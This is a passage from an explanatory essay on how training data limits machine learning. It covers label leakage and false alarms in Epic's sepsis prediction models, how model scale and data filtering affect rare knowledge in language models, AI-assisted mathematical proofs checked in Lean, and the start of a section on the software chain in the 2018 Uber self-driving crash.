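The definition of a label can also vary, so that the same record counts as a case in one place and not in another. American hospitals, for example, use several definitions of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covers 198,494 patient encounters (visits or stays) at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the Boston area. Of these, 5,832 met Sepsis-3, the international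 consensus definition, 3,881 met the definition used for public-health surveillance, and 2,366 met the one used for federal quality reporting.

Changes in the inputs affect the bound through *d*. A change in how cases are labeled raises λ, because no single model can match conflicting labels, and a change in the base rate can raise both *d* and λ. A hospital that looks only at its incoming records may notice new kinds of patients, but it cannot learn from those records that the model's builders defined "sepsis" differently.

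### An alert that learned from doctors

About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague, and an intensive-care doctor says in Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that doctors still miss many cases. A system that could detect sepsis a few hours sooner would be very valuable.

Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software more than half of US hospitals use, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the model scores each patient's record from 0 to 100, and the surrounding software can alert staff when the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital. The first version was a logistic regression, which is roughly a weighted sum of the inputs. Epic fitted the weights on more than 400,000 encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according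 to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic had enough cases, but it had trouble with the labels and one of the inputs.

The labels used to train Epic's sepsis model came from billing codes. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who tested the model, tells Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that departments and hospitals bill differently, so a code for sepsis is an unreliable sign of who had it. Epic also set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab tests. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised would probably have no code, and would go into the training data as a healthy case. Training then penalises the model for giving that patient a high score, although an alert would help missed patients most.

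The problem came from using antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspects a serious infection and orders antibiotics, the order goes into the record and the score rises. In past records, these orders predict sepsis very well because most patients with sepsis get antibiotics. But at the bedside, the alert arrives after the doctor has acted. Researchers call this *label leakage*, meaning that the inputs contain information that comes from the answer.

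Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. They used the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They also measured positive predictive value and sensitivity, which is the share of real cases that the alarm catches. They then discarded the later scores in two steps.

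| Scores that count | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors ordered any test or treatment for it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria, so the last row covers the period in which a warning would have told them something new. In that period the model did slightly worse than chance. Some of the fall was unavoidable, because a record contains less information early in a stay. Like antibiotics, blood cultures leaked information to the model, because ordering a test also reveals what the doctor suspects. The AUC fell furthest, to 0.53, when Kamran and colleagues cut off the scores at the first blood culture.

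The best-known test of version 1 came from some of the same Michigan researchers in 2021. On close to 40,000 hospitalisations, the model had an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, it identified 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alarms were correct, so staff would have had to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. It raised an alarm for nearly one patient in five. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Singh told Malcom that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over how to define sepsis and when it starts. That would mean much of the gap came from labelling sepsis differently, but the patients had changed too, and a single comparison can't separate the two effects.

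The Epic sepsis model also did poorly in two public emergency departments in Houston, where Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) followed 145,885 encounters for *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. Counting only sepsis that began within six hours of the alert, version 1 caught 14.7% of cases, and 7.6% of its alarms were right. Counting sepsis at any time in the stay, 31.4% of alarms were right, but that includes alarms raised after the sepsis had started, as half of those in patients with sepsis were. The researchers think the model did poorly partly because their patients, most of them Hispanic or Black and on low incomes, differed from the ones Epic had used. That is possible, but they did not test the explanation, and they had also changed the definition of sepsis. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*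 describes a comparison of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

### Version 2

In 2022, Epic released a new model that uses boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The training label now follows the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, which did not exist when the company developed the first model, according to a spokesperson in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Hospitals can retrain the model on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

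Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each retrained it locally: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. The researchers collected the data as patients came in, after each system had switched to the new model, while the old model kept scoring the same patients silently. To compare sites, they set each site's alarm threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Specificity in the table is the share of patients without sepsis who triggered no alarm.

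| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Version 1 had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 on these patients, and 7% to 14% of its alarms were right. The new model was better at every site and every threshold.

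It also seems to depend much less on what doctors have already ordered. When Wong and colleagues counted only the scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC fell to between 0.80 and 0.90. For the patients the system caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order. The Boston results are a little more mixed. Dutta and colleagues found no fall in AUC when they counted only scores from before antibiotics or blood cultures, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test.

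Dutta and colleagues expect future versions to improve by using language models to extract information from doctors' and nurses' notes, such as a suspicion of infection. This could reintroduce leakage, because the model would be using the doctor's own suspicion. An evaluation would again have to exclude everything after the first order.

### Why most alarms are still wrong

At every one of the four sites, at least 74% of the alarms from a much better model were false. Most of this is arithmetic. If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the share of encounters with sepsis, then

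positive predictive value = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

In 10,000 encounters at Michigan, where *s* is 0.60, *c* is 0.83 and *p* is 4.1%, 410 patients would have sepsis and the alarm would catch 246 of them. It would also go off for 17% of the other 9,590, or about 1,630 patients, so 246 of 1,876 alarms would be right, or 13%. If 10% of the patients had sepsis and the same model kept the same *s* and *c*, the alarm would catch 600 of 1,000 cases and go off falsely for 1,530 of the other 9,000, and 28% of the alarms would be right.

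The assumption that nothing else changed is a strong one. In the four-site study, the two specialist centres had the most sepsis and the lowest AUCs, presumably because many of their other patients were also very ill. MetroHealth's sepsis rate was less than half of Michigan's, yet a larger share of its alarms were correct because its false-alarm rate was 4%, against Michigan's 17%.

Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a positive predictive value of about 60% might be a reasonable balance between catching cases and wearing out staff. For the model to reach that at Michigan while still catching 60% of cases, its specificity would have to rise from 83% to 98.3%. That would mean false alarms for only about 1 in 58 patients without sepsis, instead of 1 in 6.

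Plain average error is a poor target for a rare disease. In the same figures, Michigan's alarm is wrong about 18% of patients, counting the 1,630 it flags falsely and the 164 it misses. An alarm that never went off would be wrong about only 4.1%. Developers therefore have to decide how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, and the training data can't determine that.

These numbers understate the workload for staff, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues also judged each score separately, by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. On that measure, staff have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case, or 24 to 69 with a four-hour window.

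Surrounding software can reduce the number of alerts with a silencing rule, which suppresses further alerts for a patient for eight hours after each one. In a simulation at the four sites, the rule cut alerts substantially, but most of the remaining ones were still false. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying effect at three hospitals around Boston, where version 2 was running without showing its scores to anyone. Its AUC was 0.62 when each score was judged separately, and fell to 0.53 with eight hours of silence after each alert. Patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off an early alert, and the rule then mutes the alerts closer to the event. This is a real drawback, but the calculation is harsh because it counts an alert ten hours before sepsis as false, when in practice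 it might have led a nurse to watch the patient more closely.

### What local data fixed

The large improvement from version 1 to version 2 may not be due to local retraining alone, because Epic changed the label, the type of model and the inputs at the same time. All four sites in the study had retrained the model, so Wong and colleagues say they cannot tell how it would have performed without retraining.

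Tuttle and colleagues tested the general version with no local training. Its patient-level AUC was 0.86, in the middle of the range for the retrained models. This fits the idea that much of the gain came from better labels and a better model, but it is only suggestive, because the hospitals and some details of the method differ. Dutta and colleagues suggest instead that local training may be why version 2 did as well in their hospitals as it had in Epic's own tests, since models usually do worse in new hospitals.

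A hospital needs to compare the scores with what happened to its own patients before choosing a threshold. Even after retraining, the score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Epic recommends starting with 25. That would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan. At Emory it would catch more than 60%, but with more false alarms than a threshold of 37.

Other limits remain however much local data a hospital has:

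- Version 2 gives no reliable score in the first hour unless the results of a blood count are available. At Michigan, 30% of the sepsis cases began in that gap, and the researchers left them out. The alarm that "caught 60%" therefore caught about 42% of all the cases.
- Some patients are harder to tell apart. The retrained Boston model, predicting sepsis within eight hours, had an AUC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everybody looks ill.
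- Sepsis-3 still depends on the doctors. In these studies, a patient counts as a case only if somebody ordered a culture and antibiotics, so sepsis that nobody treated is still missing from the data.

The dependence on doctors also makes it harder to test a model that is already in use. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help determine whether the patient counts as a case, so the alert can seem more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates stayed in line with past rates after the switch, which is reassuring. But all four sites had been using the old alert before, so the past rates may already include some of the effect.

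A better label does not end the argument over which label to use. When Dutta and colleagues scored the Boston model against the three definitions, the AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for the quality-reporting definition and 0.85 for the surveillance definition. At balanced thresholds, 11.4%, 6.8% and 5.9% of alarms were correct, respectively. The model ranked patients best on the quality-reporting definition, which it had not learned from, but fewer patients met that definition, so a larger share of its alarms were wrong than under Sepsis-3.

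A model with many false alarms can still be useful if checking a patient takes little effort and missing one could do great harm. MetroHealth ran a randomised study of the first version of the sepsis model in its emergency department. Patients whose doctors and pharmacists could see the sepsis warning got antibiotics sooner, and spent more days alive and out of hospital, than those with usual care. The version was much criticised, but it seems to have helped there.

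What happens after an alert probably matters as much as the alert's accuracy. Another Epic model predicts whether a patient is getting worse for any reason. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study in which one of this model's alerts automatically called the hospital's emergency team, and fewer inpatients died. The study found an association, so other changes in care could have contributed, but a system that sends a team to the bedside has an obvious advantage over one that puts another message on a screen. The four-site study of version 2 was not designed to show whether that version's alerts save lives.

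### Who looks after the data

Problems with labels like Epic's are common. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), a Google Research paper, is the best-known account of how such problems arise. In mid-2020 the researchers interviewed 53 people building AI for uses such as cancer detection and landslide warnings in India, the United States and four African countries. They found that 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", their term for a data problem that causes compounding trouble later, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. One team had trained a model on clean images to detect eye disease, and it failed in use when the images had small specks of dust on them. The inputs had changed, and a few dusty images in the test set would have revealed the problem.

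The 92% is a share of people, recruited partly through personal contacts, so it doesn't mean that 92% of projects fail. The interviews are better evidence about the causes. Data work lacked the prestige of building models, and the damage tended to appear long after the mistake, often once the system was in use.

The job has changed since then, because developers now use models to produce and check the data. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations between April and June 2026, more than half of them working on cars and other safety-critical systems. One relied on synthetic scenarios for rare situations that a team might never record on real roads. Another explained that if a team generates new examples from a few real ones, they all cluster around those few, so the dataset grows without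 covering the borderline cases. A third was happy with synthetic scenes because outdoor depth measurements are unreliable, while a simulator provides the exact distance to everything in the scene. Synthetic data are good when the people creating them know the right answer, and that knowledge was the weak point of Watson's invented patients.

One engineer in the study had a way to find bad labels in road recordings, which are far too numerous to check by hand. The team trains a model on all the labels, runs it over the same data and looks for recordings where its error is unusually high. The label is often wrong, and the team corrects it before the next round of training. Gopinath and colleagues point out that the method is circular, because the model was trained on the labels it is used to check. The method will find a lane marking that one annotator misplaced, but if all the annotators make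 the same mistake, the model's error will not be unusually high and the method will miss it. The same would be true of a kind of sepsis that doctors routinely miss.

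## How far scale loosens the data limit in language models

Many people dismiss chatbots as only able to repeat what they have read. Skuse describes this view in *When the Stochastic Parrot Spoke for Itself… and Flew Away*, where sceptics hold that language models understand nothing and simply memorise and regurgitate their training data. If that were true, a language model would be in much the same position as the first Epic sepsis alert. It would have far more examples, but it couldn't handle anything missing from them.

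The claim that language models only repeat their training data is wrong. They lose much of that data, especially the rare parts, and they can produce correct results that nobody had written down. Greater size and more computing power help them retain more and produce more such results, up to a point.

### Why rare facts get lost

In the first stage of training, each passage slightly adjusts the model's weights so that the model predicts that passage better. A fact that appears in a tiny share of passages gets a tiny share of these adjustments, and the adjustments for common material may undo them before the fact appears again.

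*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys other ways in which models lose rare facts. Guessing from a common pattern often takes less of a model's capacity than storing the particular case, so the model may describe anyone born in eighteenth-century France as a peasant. The software that cuts text into tokens tends to break rare names into many fragments, which further weakens the signal the model learns from. A model may also fail to produce a fact stored in its weights, because the software that picks each next token usually ignores unlikely candidates, which may include the right answer to an obscure question.

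Larger models hold on to more. This could simply mean that they learn faster and that a small model would catch up if it had enough text. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that often it would not. They start from a formula that fits the error of language models well:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *L*₀ + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

The formula gives a model's error as *L*₀ + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β, where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of training text, *L*₀ is the error that can't be removed, and *A* and *B* are constants. Earlier research put α at about 0.46 and β at about 0.51. More text shrinks the last term towards zero but doesn't change the middle one. Ten times as many weights make the middle term about 2.9 times smaller, and the smaller model can't make up that difference with any amount of text. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula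 may not hold at such extremes, so they went on to look for the mechanism.

They first studied a problem simple enough to solve exactly, in which a model learns many prediction tasks at once. Each task depends on several features, and some features matter more than others. They proved that the best model with room for *N* features keeps the *N* with the highest utility, where

utility = how often the task occurs × how much the feature matters to it

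Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the examples and a rare one 5%, and that in each task the features matter in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. Multiplying these by the task's share gives the common task's features utilities of about 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A model with room for four features uses all four for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one, however long it trains. A model with room for five also learns the rare task's best feature. The smaller model could have learned the rare task if it had been trained on that task alone.

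In another experiment, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for long stretches of training and supplied the missed examples in one batch after each stretch, so the total stayed the same. The small models improved after each batch but lost the improvement before the next one, while the larger models kept some of it and built on it.

The same thing happened in real language models. The researchers trained versions of OLMo, an open model, with between 4 million and 4 billion weights on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, and mixed in examples of two invented tasks. One was a hidden ranking of 100 arbitrary tokens, where each example gave two tokens and a label for how they compare. The models trained on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and were tested on the other half, so a model that had only memorised its examples would fail. The researchers varied how often the examples appeared,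 from about a thousand per training batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks from much rarer examples.

Huang and colleagues suggest that memorising can help a model learn a general rule, because a model that retains scattered examples for longer has more chance to find what they have in common. This weakens the usual contrast between models that memorise and models that learn. The models they tested were far smaller than the largest current ones, some of which have more than a trillion weights. The researchers also point out that training a model on more examples of a rare task may be cheaper than building a bigger model.

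*What Improves During Pretraining?* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence about when models pick up patchy knowledge. The study used eight models, each trained on web text from a single year, to sort 16,239 benchmark questions by how much the models' predictions varied from year to year. Large variation suggests that the web covers a subject unevenly. The study then followed six other models through training. These models performed similarly on the two kinds of question early on, but later improved faster on the variable ones. They ended up better on the variable questions by 7.3 points on average, which would not be expected if models simply learned rare knowledge last. Adjusting for difficulty cut the gap to as little as 1.4 points. Variation also isn't the same as rarity, so the study is weak support at best for the idea that models learn rare knowledge later.

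### Thirty-two models and an uncertain birthday

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, measured how much obscure knowledge current models hold. From web pages that a standard quality filter discards, they used a language model to find pairs that contradict each other about the same fact. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August. They turned the contradictions into 8,254 candidate questions and kept those for which a search agent found authoritative support for both accounts and human reviewers agreed. Removing duplicates left 1,094 questions.

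The 32 models had to answer from memory, without searching. Pan and colleagues counted an answer as complete if it gave every verified account and no false ones, partial if it gave only some of them, and failed if it gave none or included a false one.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion weights | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 12.3% | 46.3% | 41.5% |
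| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 28.2% | 57.2% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |

Size greatly affected whether a model recalled anything correct. The smallest Qwen model failed on four questions in five, while the best models in the test failed on about one in forty. That is impressive for facts taken from discarded web pages, but the facts were less obscure than the pages because each account also had to appear in an authoritative source, where the models may have learned it.

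Completeness improved much less. No model tested gave a complete answer to 206 of the questions. Some of these answers may have left out information the model had learned, because someone who asks for a birth date normally expects one date, and a model that has learned two may give only one. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 points, so its weights evidently contained some of the missing accounts.

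The rest looks like the effect that Huang and colleagues describe. Pan and colleagues counted how many pages in their collection supported each account. The models were more likely to recall the fact at all when more pages supported the popular account, and their answers were more complete when more pages supported the less popular one. These are only associations, since companies rarely publish their models' training data. The models gave complete answers most often about people, organisations and events (38.7% on average) and least often about consumer products (6.2%).

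### Whether to throw text away

Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers filter it because it contains a great deal of spam, boilerplate and gibberish, though the pages they discard may also contain facts that models could learn. One widely used filtered version, DCLM, keeps about 1% of the archive.

The case for filtering is that computing time costs money and a model learns more per token from good text. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) report in *FLUX* that a model with 3 billion weights needed 39 billion tokens of their filtered text to match the score it reached with 60 billion tokens of DCLM, a saving of 34.4% in training compute. DCLM is also filtered, however, so this doesn't compare filtered text with raw text. A smaller experiment of theirs comes closer to that comparison. A model with 530 million weights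 scored 41.8 when they removed only adult sites and other languages from its training text, and 44.2 when they also applied standard quality filters, which removed 45% of what was left.

The benchmark scores probably overstate the FLUX filter's quality a little, because one of its two final classifiers learned to favour pages that resemble the training questions of the nine benchmarks in the evaluation. This isn't cheating, since the classifier wasn't trained on the test questions, but the filter partly judged text by its resemblance to benchmark questions.

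Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, looked into what such classifiers select. Developers train a classifier to tell a small trusted collection from ordinary web text, and keep the web pages that it scores highest. In effect, it ranks a page *x* by the ratio

*p*(*x* in the trusted collection) / *p*(*x* in ordinary web text)

so a page can score well mostly because it is unlike the rest of the web. Models trained on more strictly filtered text generally did better on a benchmark of school science questions, but often got worse at predicting the trusted text itself. With some collections, they did worse at this than a model trained on unfiltered text. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the filter works by clearing out noise. They add that a perfectly trained model would handle messy text best by learning from messy text, so any advantage of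 clean text on that job comes from the imperfections of real training.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked what happens when computing power stops being the constraint. They define the value of a dataset *D* as the lowest error that anyone could reach with it:

*L*\*(*D*) = min over *M* and *N* of the error after training a model with *M* weights for *N* steps on *D*

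The researchers could not afford to train on their whole 240-trillion-token copy of Common Crawl, so they drew random samples, or pools, of 670 million to 10 billion tokens. On the smallest pool, they compared the raw text with five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. Across the experiments, the models ranged from 15 million to 7 billion weights, and longer runs went over the same text many times. They measured error by how well each model predicted text from three cleaner collections.

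For the smallest model, four of the five filtered versions beat the raw text and showed no sign of losing their lead. For models with 330 million weights or more, the raw text overtook all five if training went on long enough, and it did so earlier for larger models.

Mohri and colleagues then deliberately added junk text, using strings of random letters and extra web pages with the words in random order. The random strings did little lasting harm to large models. A model with 330 million weights eventually did better with the scrambled pages than without them, except when the researchers added eight times as much scrambled text as real text, and that run was still improving when it ended. The scrambled pages probably helped because they still show which words occur together. A jumbled version of "The capital of France is Paris" still puts France near Paris. The researchers theorize that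 a large enough model can handle bad text with parts of itself that do not disturb the rest, while a small model lacks the capacity to do this. This resembles the competition between common and rare tasks in the OLMo experiments.

We can only judge by extrapolation whether this matters to the companies that train the biggest models. For a model with a billion weights, training on raw text overtook training on text filtered with RefinedWeb, which keeps 13% of the text, after about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens. It took about three passes for 2 billion tokens and ten for 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extended the trend first with a fixed number of training tokens per weight, then with a fixed number of passes. Both methods put the crossing point for all 240 trillion tokens near 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They estimate that the largest training runs so far used about 5 ×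 10²⁶ and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. The crossing point is therefore about 2,000 times beyond current runs and ten times beyond the forecast, but the trend comes from pools at least 24,000 times smaller than the full 240 trillion tokens. If these estimates are right, filtering will still help the largest training runs for the rest of the decade.

The two camps therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. When there is more good text than a developer has the computing power to train on, it makes sense to use the good text first. When the developer has enough computing power to go over everything several times, discarding text only loses information. FLUX deals with the first case, where computing power is scarce, and Mohri and colleagues studied the second, where text is scarce.

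Some text is likely to do harm at any scale. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model which reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn the wrong capital. In the terms used for the sepsis models, wrong labels still harm a large model, though strange inputs do not. They checked for such errors by matching keywords from exam questions to pages in Common Crawl and having GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or refuted the right answer. In all four subjects they report, supporting pages outnumbered refuting ones by more than ten to one. This was a brief check on textbook subjects, and the pages date from before 2023, when the web contained little AI-written text. It provides little evidence about the accuracy of pages on miracle cures or of product reviews.

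### Practice that no text contains

Text is not the only source of training data. In reinforcement learning, the model also learns from its own attempts at problems, which a program can grade when the answers are checkable. Call the problem *x* and the attempt *y*. Let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model produces that attempt, and *r*(*x*, *y*) the grade, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The aim of training is to raise the average grade,

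E[*r*(*x*, *y*)], with *y* drawn from *p*(*y* | *x*)

The simplest method moves the weights in the direction

*r*(*x*, *y*) · ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*)

The second factor is the direction of adjustment that makes the attempt more likely. The first stage of training makes the same kind of adjustment for a passage from the web, but here the model wrote the passage itself, and the grade determines whether the adjustment happens. The checker adds information that was in no document, namely which of the model's own attempts work. Companies use more elaborate versions of the same principle. The Go program that learned without any human games also used it, with the rules of the game as the checker.

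A model that learns from its own attempts still depends on its training text, because it needs an occasional success to learn from. If one attempt in a thousand is right, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one success. If one in a million is right, the chance is 0.1%, and the model learns nothing from nearly all the computing time. It must first learn enough from text to solve the problem occasionally. Developers can also start with easier problems and move to harder ones.

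### Proofs that nobody had written

Mathematics is the clearest test of the claim that language models only repeat their training data. An open problem has no published solution to copy, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem described in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In August, Anthropic announced a result about the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture that certain points, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out, all lie on one line. Staff had asked Claude to prove the hypothesis. It failed, but it did prove that a larger share of the points lie on the line than mathematicians had been able to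 show. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one. The article also stressed that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

Three months later, on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The maintainers of Lean and its main library certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is the library's own statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University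 of Waterloo, which found that the proof rests only on Lean's three standard axioms. A 76,000-line version followed within five days and also passed.

A week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the forecasting site Metaculus predicted a solution around 2035, and in July the forecast had been in the 2040s (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

The proof uses human ideas, so a defender of the parrot view can reply that it rearranges them. Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio has remarked that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, said an earlier AI result in geometry used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". Gowers still thought that no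 human should get credit for the solution. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and people don't usually call their proofs repetition. If "repeating" includes finding a proof that nobody had found in more than 160 years, then saying that a model only repeats doesn't rule out much of what it could do.

Copying is a more serious worry where people were already working on the same problem. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working with Alpöge on a related problem, alleged that OpenAI had tackled it after learning of their method. OpenAI denied this, according to another Scientific American report. Nobody has a comparable rival claim to the Riemann proof. The closest is a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, which takes a different route and which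 Masullo says is far from ready.

### How much the human guide mattered

The evidence on how much people contributed to these results varies a lot from case to case. TechSpot reports that for the August result, the staff mostly offered encouragement, including telling Claude to "believe in itself". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta's reporting that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

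The Riemann proof took months of work with an expert. Alpöge writes in his announcement that he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and that he steered the work towards the right full-scale version. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He credits Claude with choosing how long a chain of transformations the argument needs, a step he expects to astonish other mathematicians. Quanta concludes that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI.

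Alpöge works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and the main account of who did what is his own. But he gives a human a larger part than Anthropic might have liked, which makes his account more believable. The cases suggest that models can find new mathematics with very little help, and that on the hardest problem of the year, a person who knew where to look made a real difference, though a person with the same knowledge and no model had not solved it.

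### What remains out of reach

Scale doesn't help a model with events after training, because its weights have stopped changing. The model may keep giving last year's answer as if it were current, a failure Badhe and colleagues call the "New Tail". More text from before the cutoff can't fix this form of distribution shift, but web search can supply the missing facts if the surrounding software provides it.

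Larger models are better at rare knowledge, but the gains are uneven. Badhe and colleagues cite research in which models did badly in Amharic and Sepedi, and a test in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant signs. They also note that models that do well on standard bar exam questions often invent answers about local statutes and lower-court procedures. Newer models have probably narrowed these gaps, but the web will always contain less text about a local court's rules than about the bar exam.

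Work that is hard to check poses a different problem. After the Riemann proof, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, wrote that the methods behind it should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Mowshowitz quotes this as a warning, but it also implies a limit, because no program can test whether a legal strategy was wise or a treatment plan will look right in ten years. A person, or another model trained on people's judgements, has to grade such work, and reinforcement learning then pushes the model being trained towards whatever that grader approves of. Epic's first sepsis model had a similar problem, because its labels recorded what hospitals had billed for.

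Even in mathematics, the checker covers only part of the work. Three researchers whose paper Torres summarises showed that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof, so the computer check does not verify the written argument. Alpöge released no readable version of the Riemann proof because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. One expert told Quanta that his short sketch of the argument "reads like it was written by an insane person". By 22 November, Rubinstein had used three companies' AI systems to produce a 265-page draft guide for human readers, which relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

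## How hand-written software shapes what a learned component does: self-driving cars

A self-driving car has a long chain of software components between its sensors and its brakes, and engineers have traditionally written many of them by hand. Even when the learned components are right, a later component can keep the car from responding correctly. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman whom its sensors had first detected more than five seconds earlier.

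### From sensor to brake

The chain starts with sensing, in which cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) record the car's surroundings. Recognition picks objects out of these recordings and labels them, for example as vehicles or pedestrians. Tracking connects sightings of the same object over time, which gives its speed and direction. Prediction estimates where the object will go, planning chooses the car's own path and speed, and the last step turns the plan into steering and braking. In a system built this way, the planner works from a labelled object with a predicted path rather than a picture of somebody crossing the road, so a mistake in the label or the path can affect how the car brakes.

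The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, described the steps in Uber's self-driving software in unusual detail in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and the accompanying *Vehicle Automation Report*. Neither document separates the learned steps from the hand-written ones. Recognition was almost certainly learned, since neural networks were by then the usual way to label objects in camera and lidar data. The later steps look hand-written, because the Board describes them as fixed rules with round numbers.

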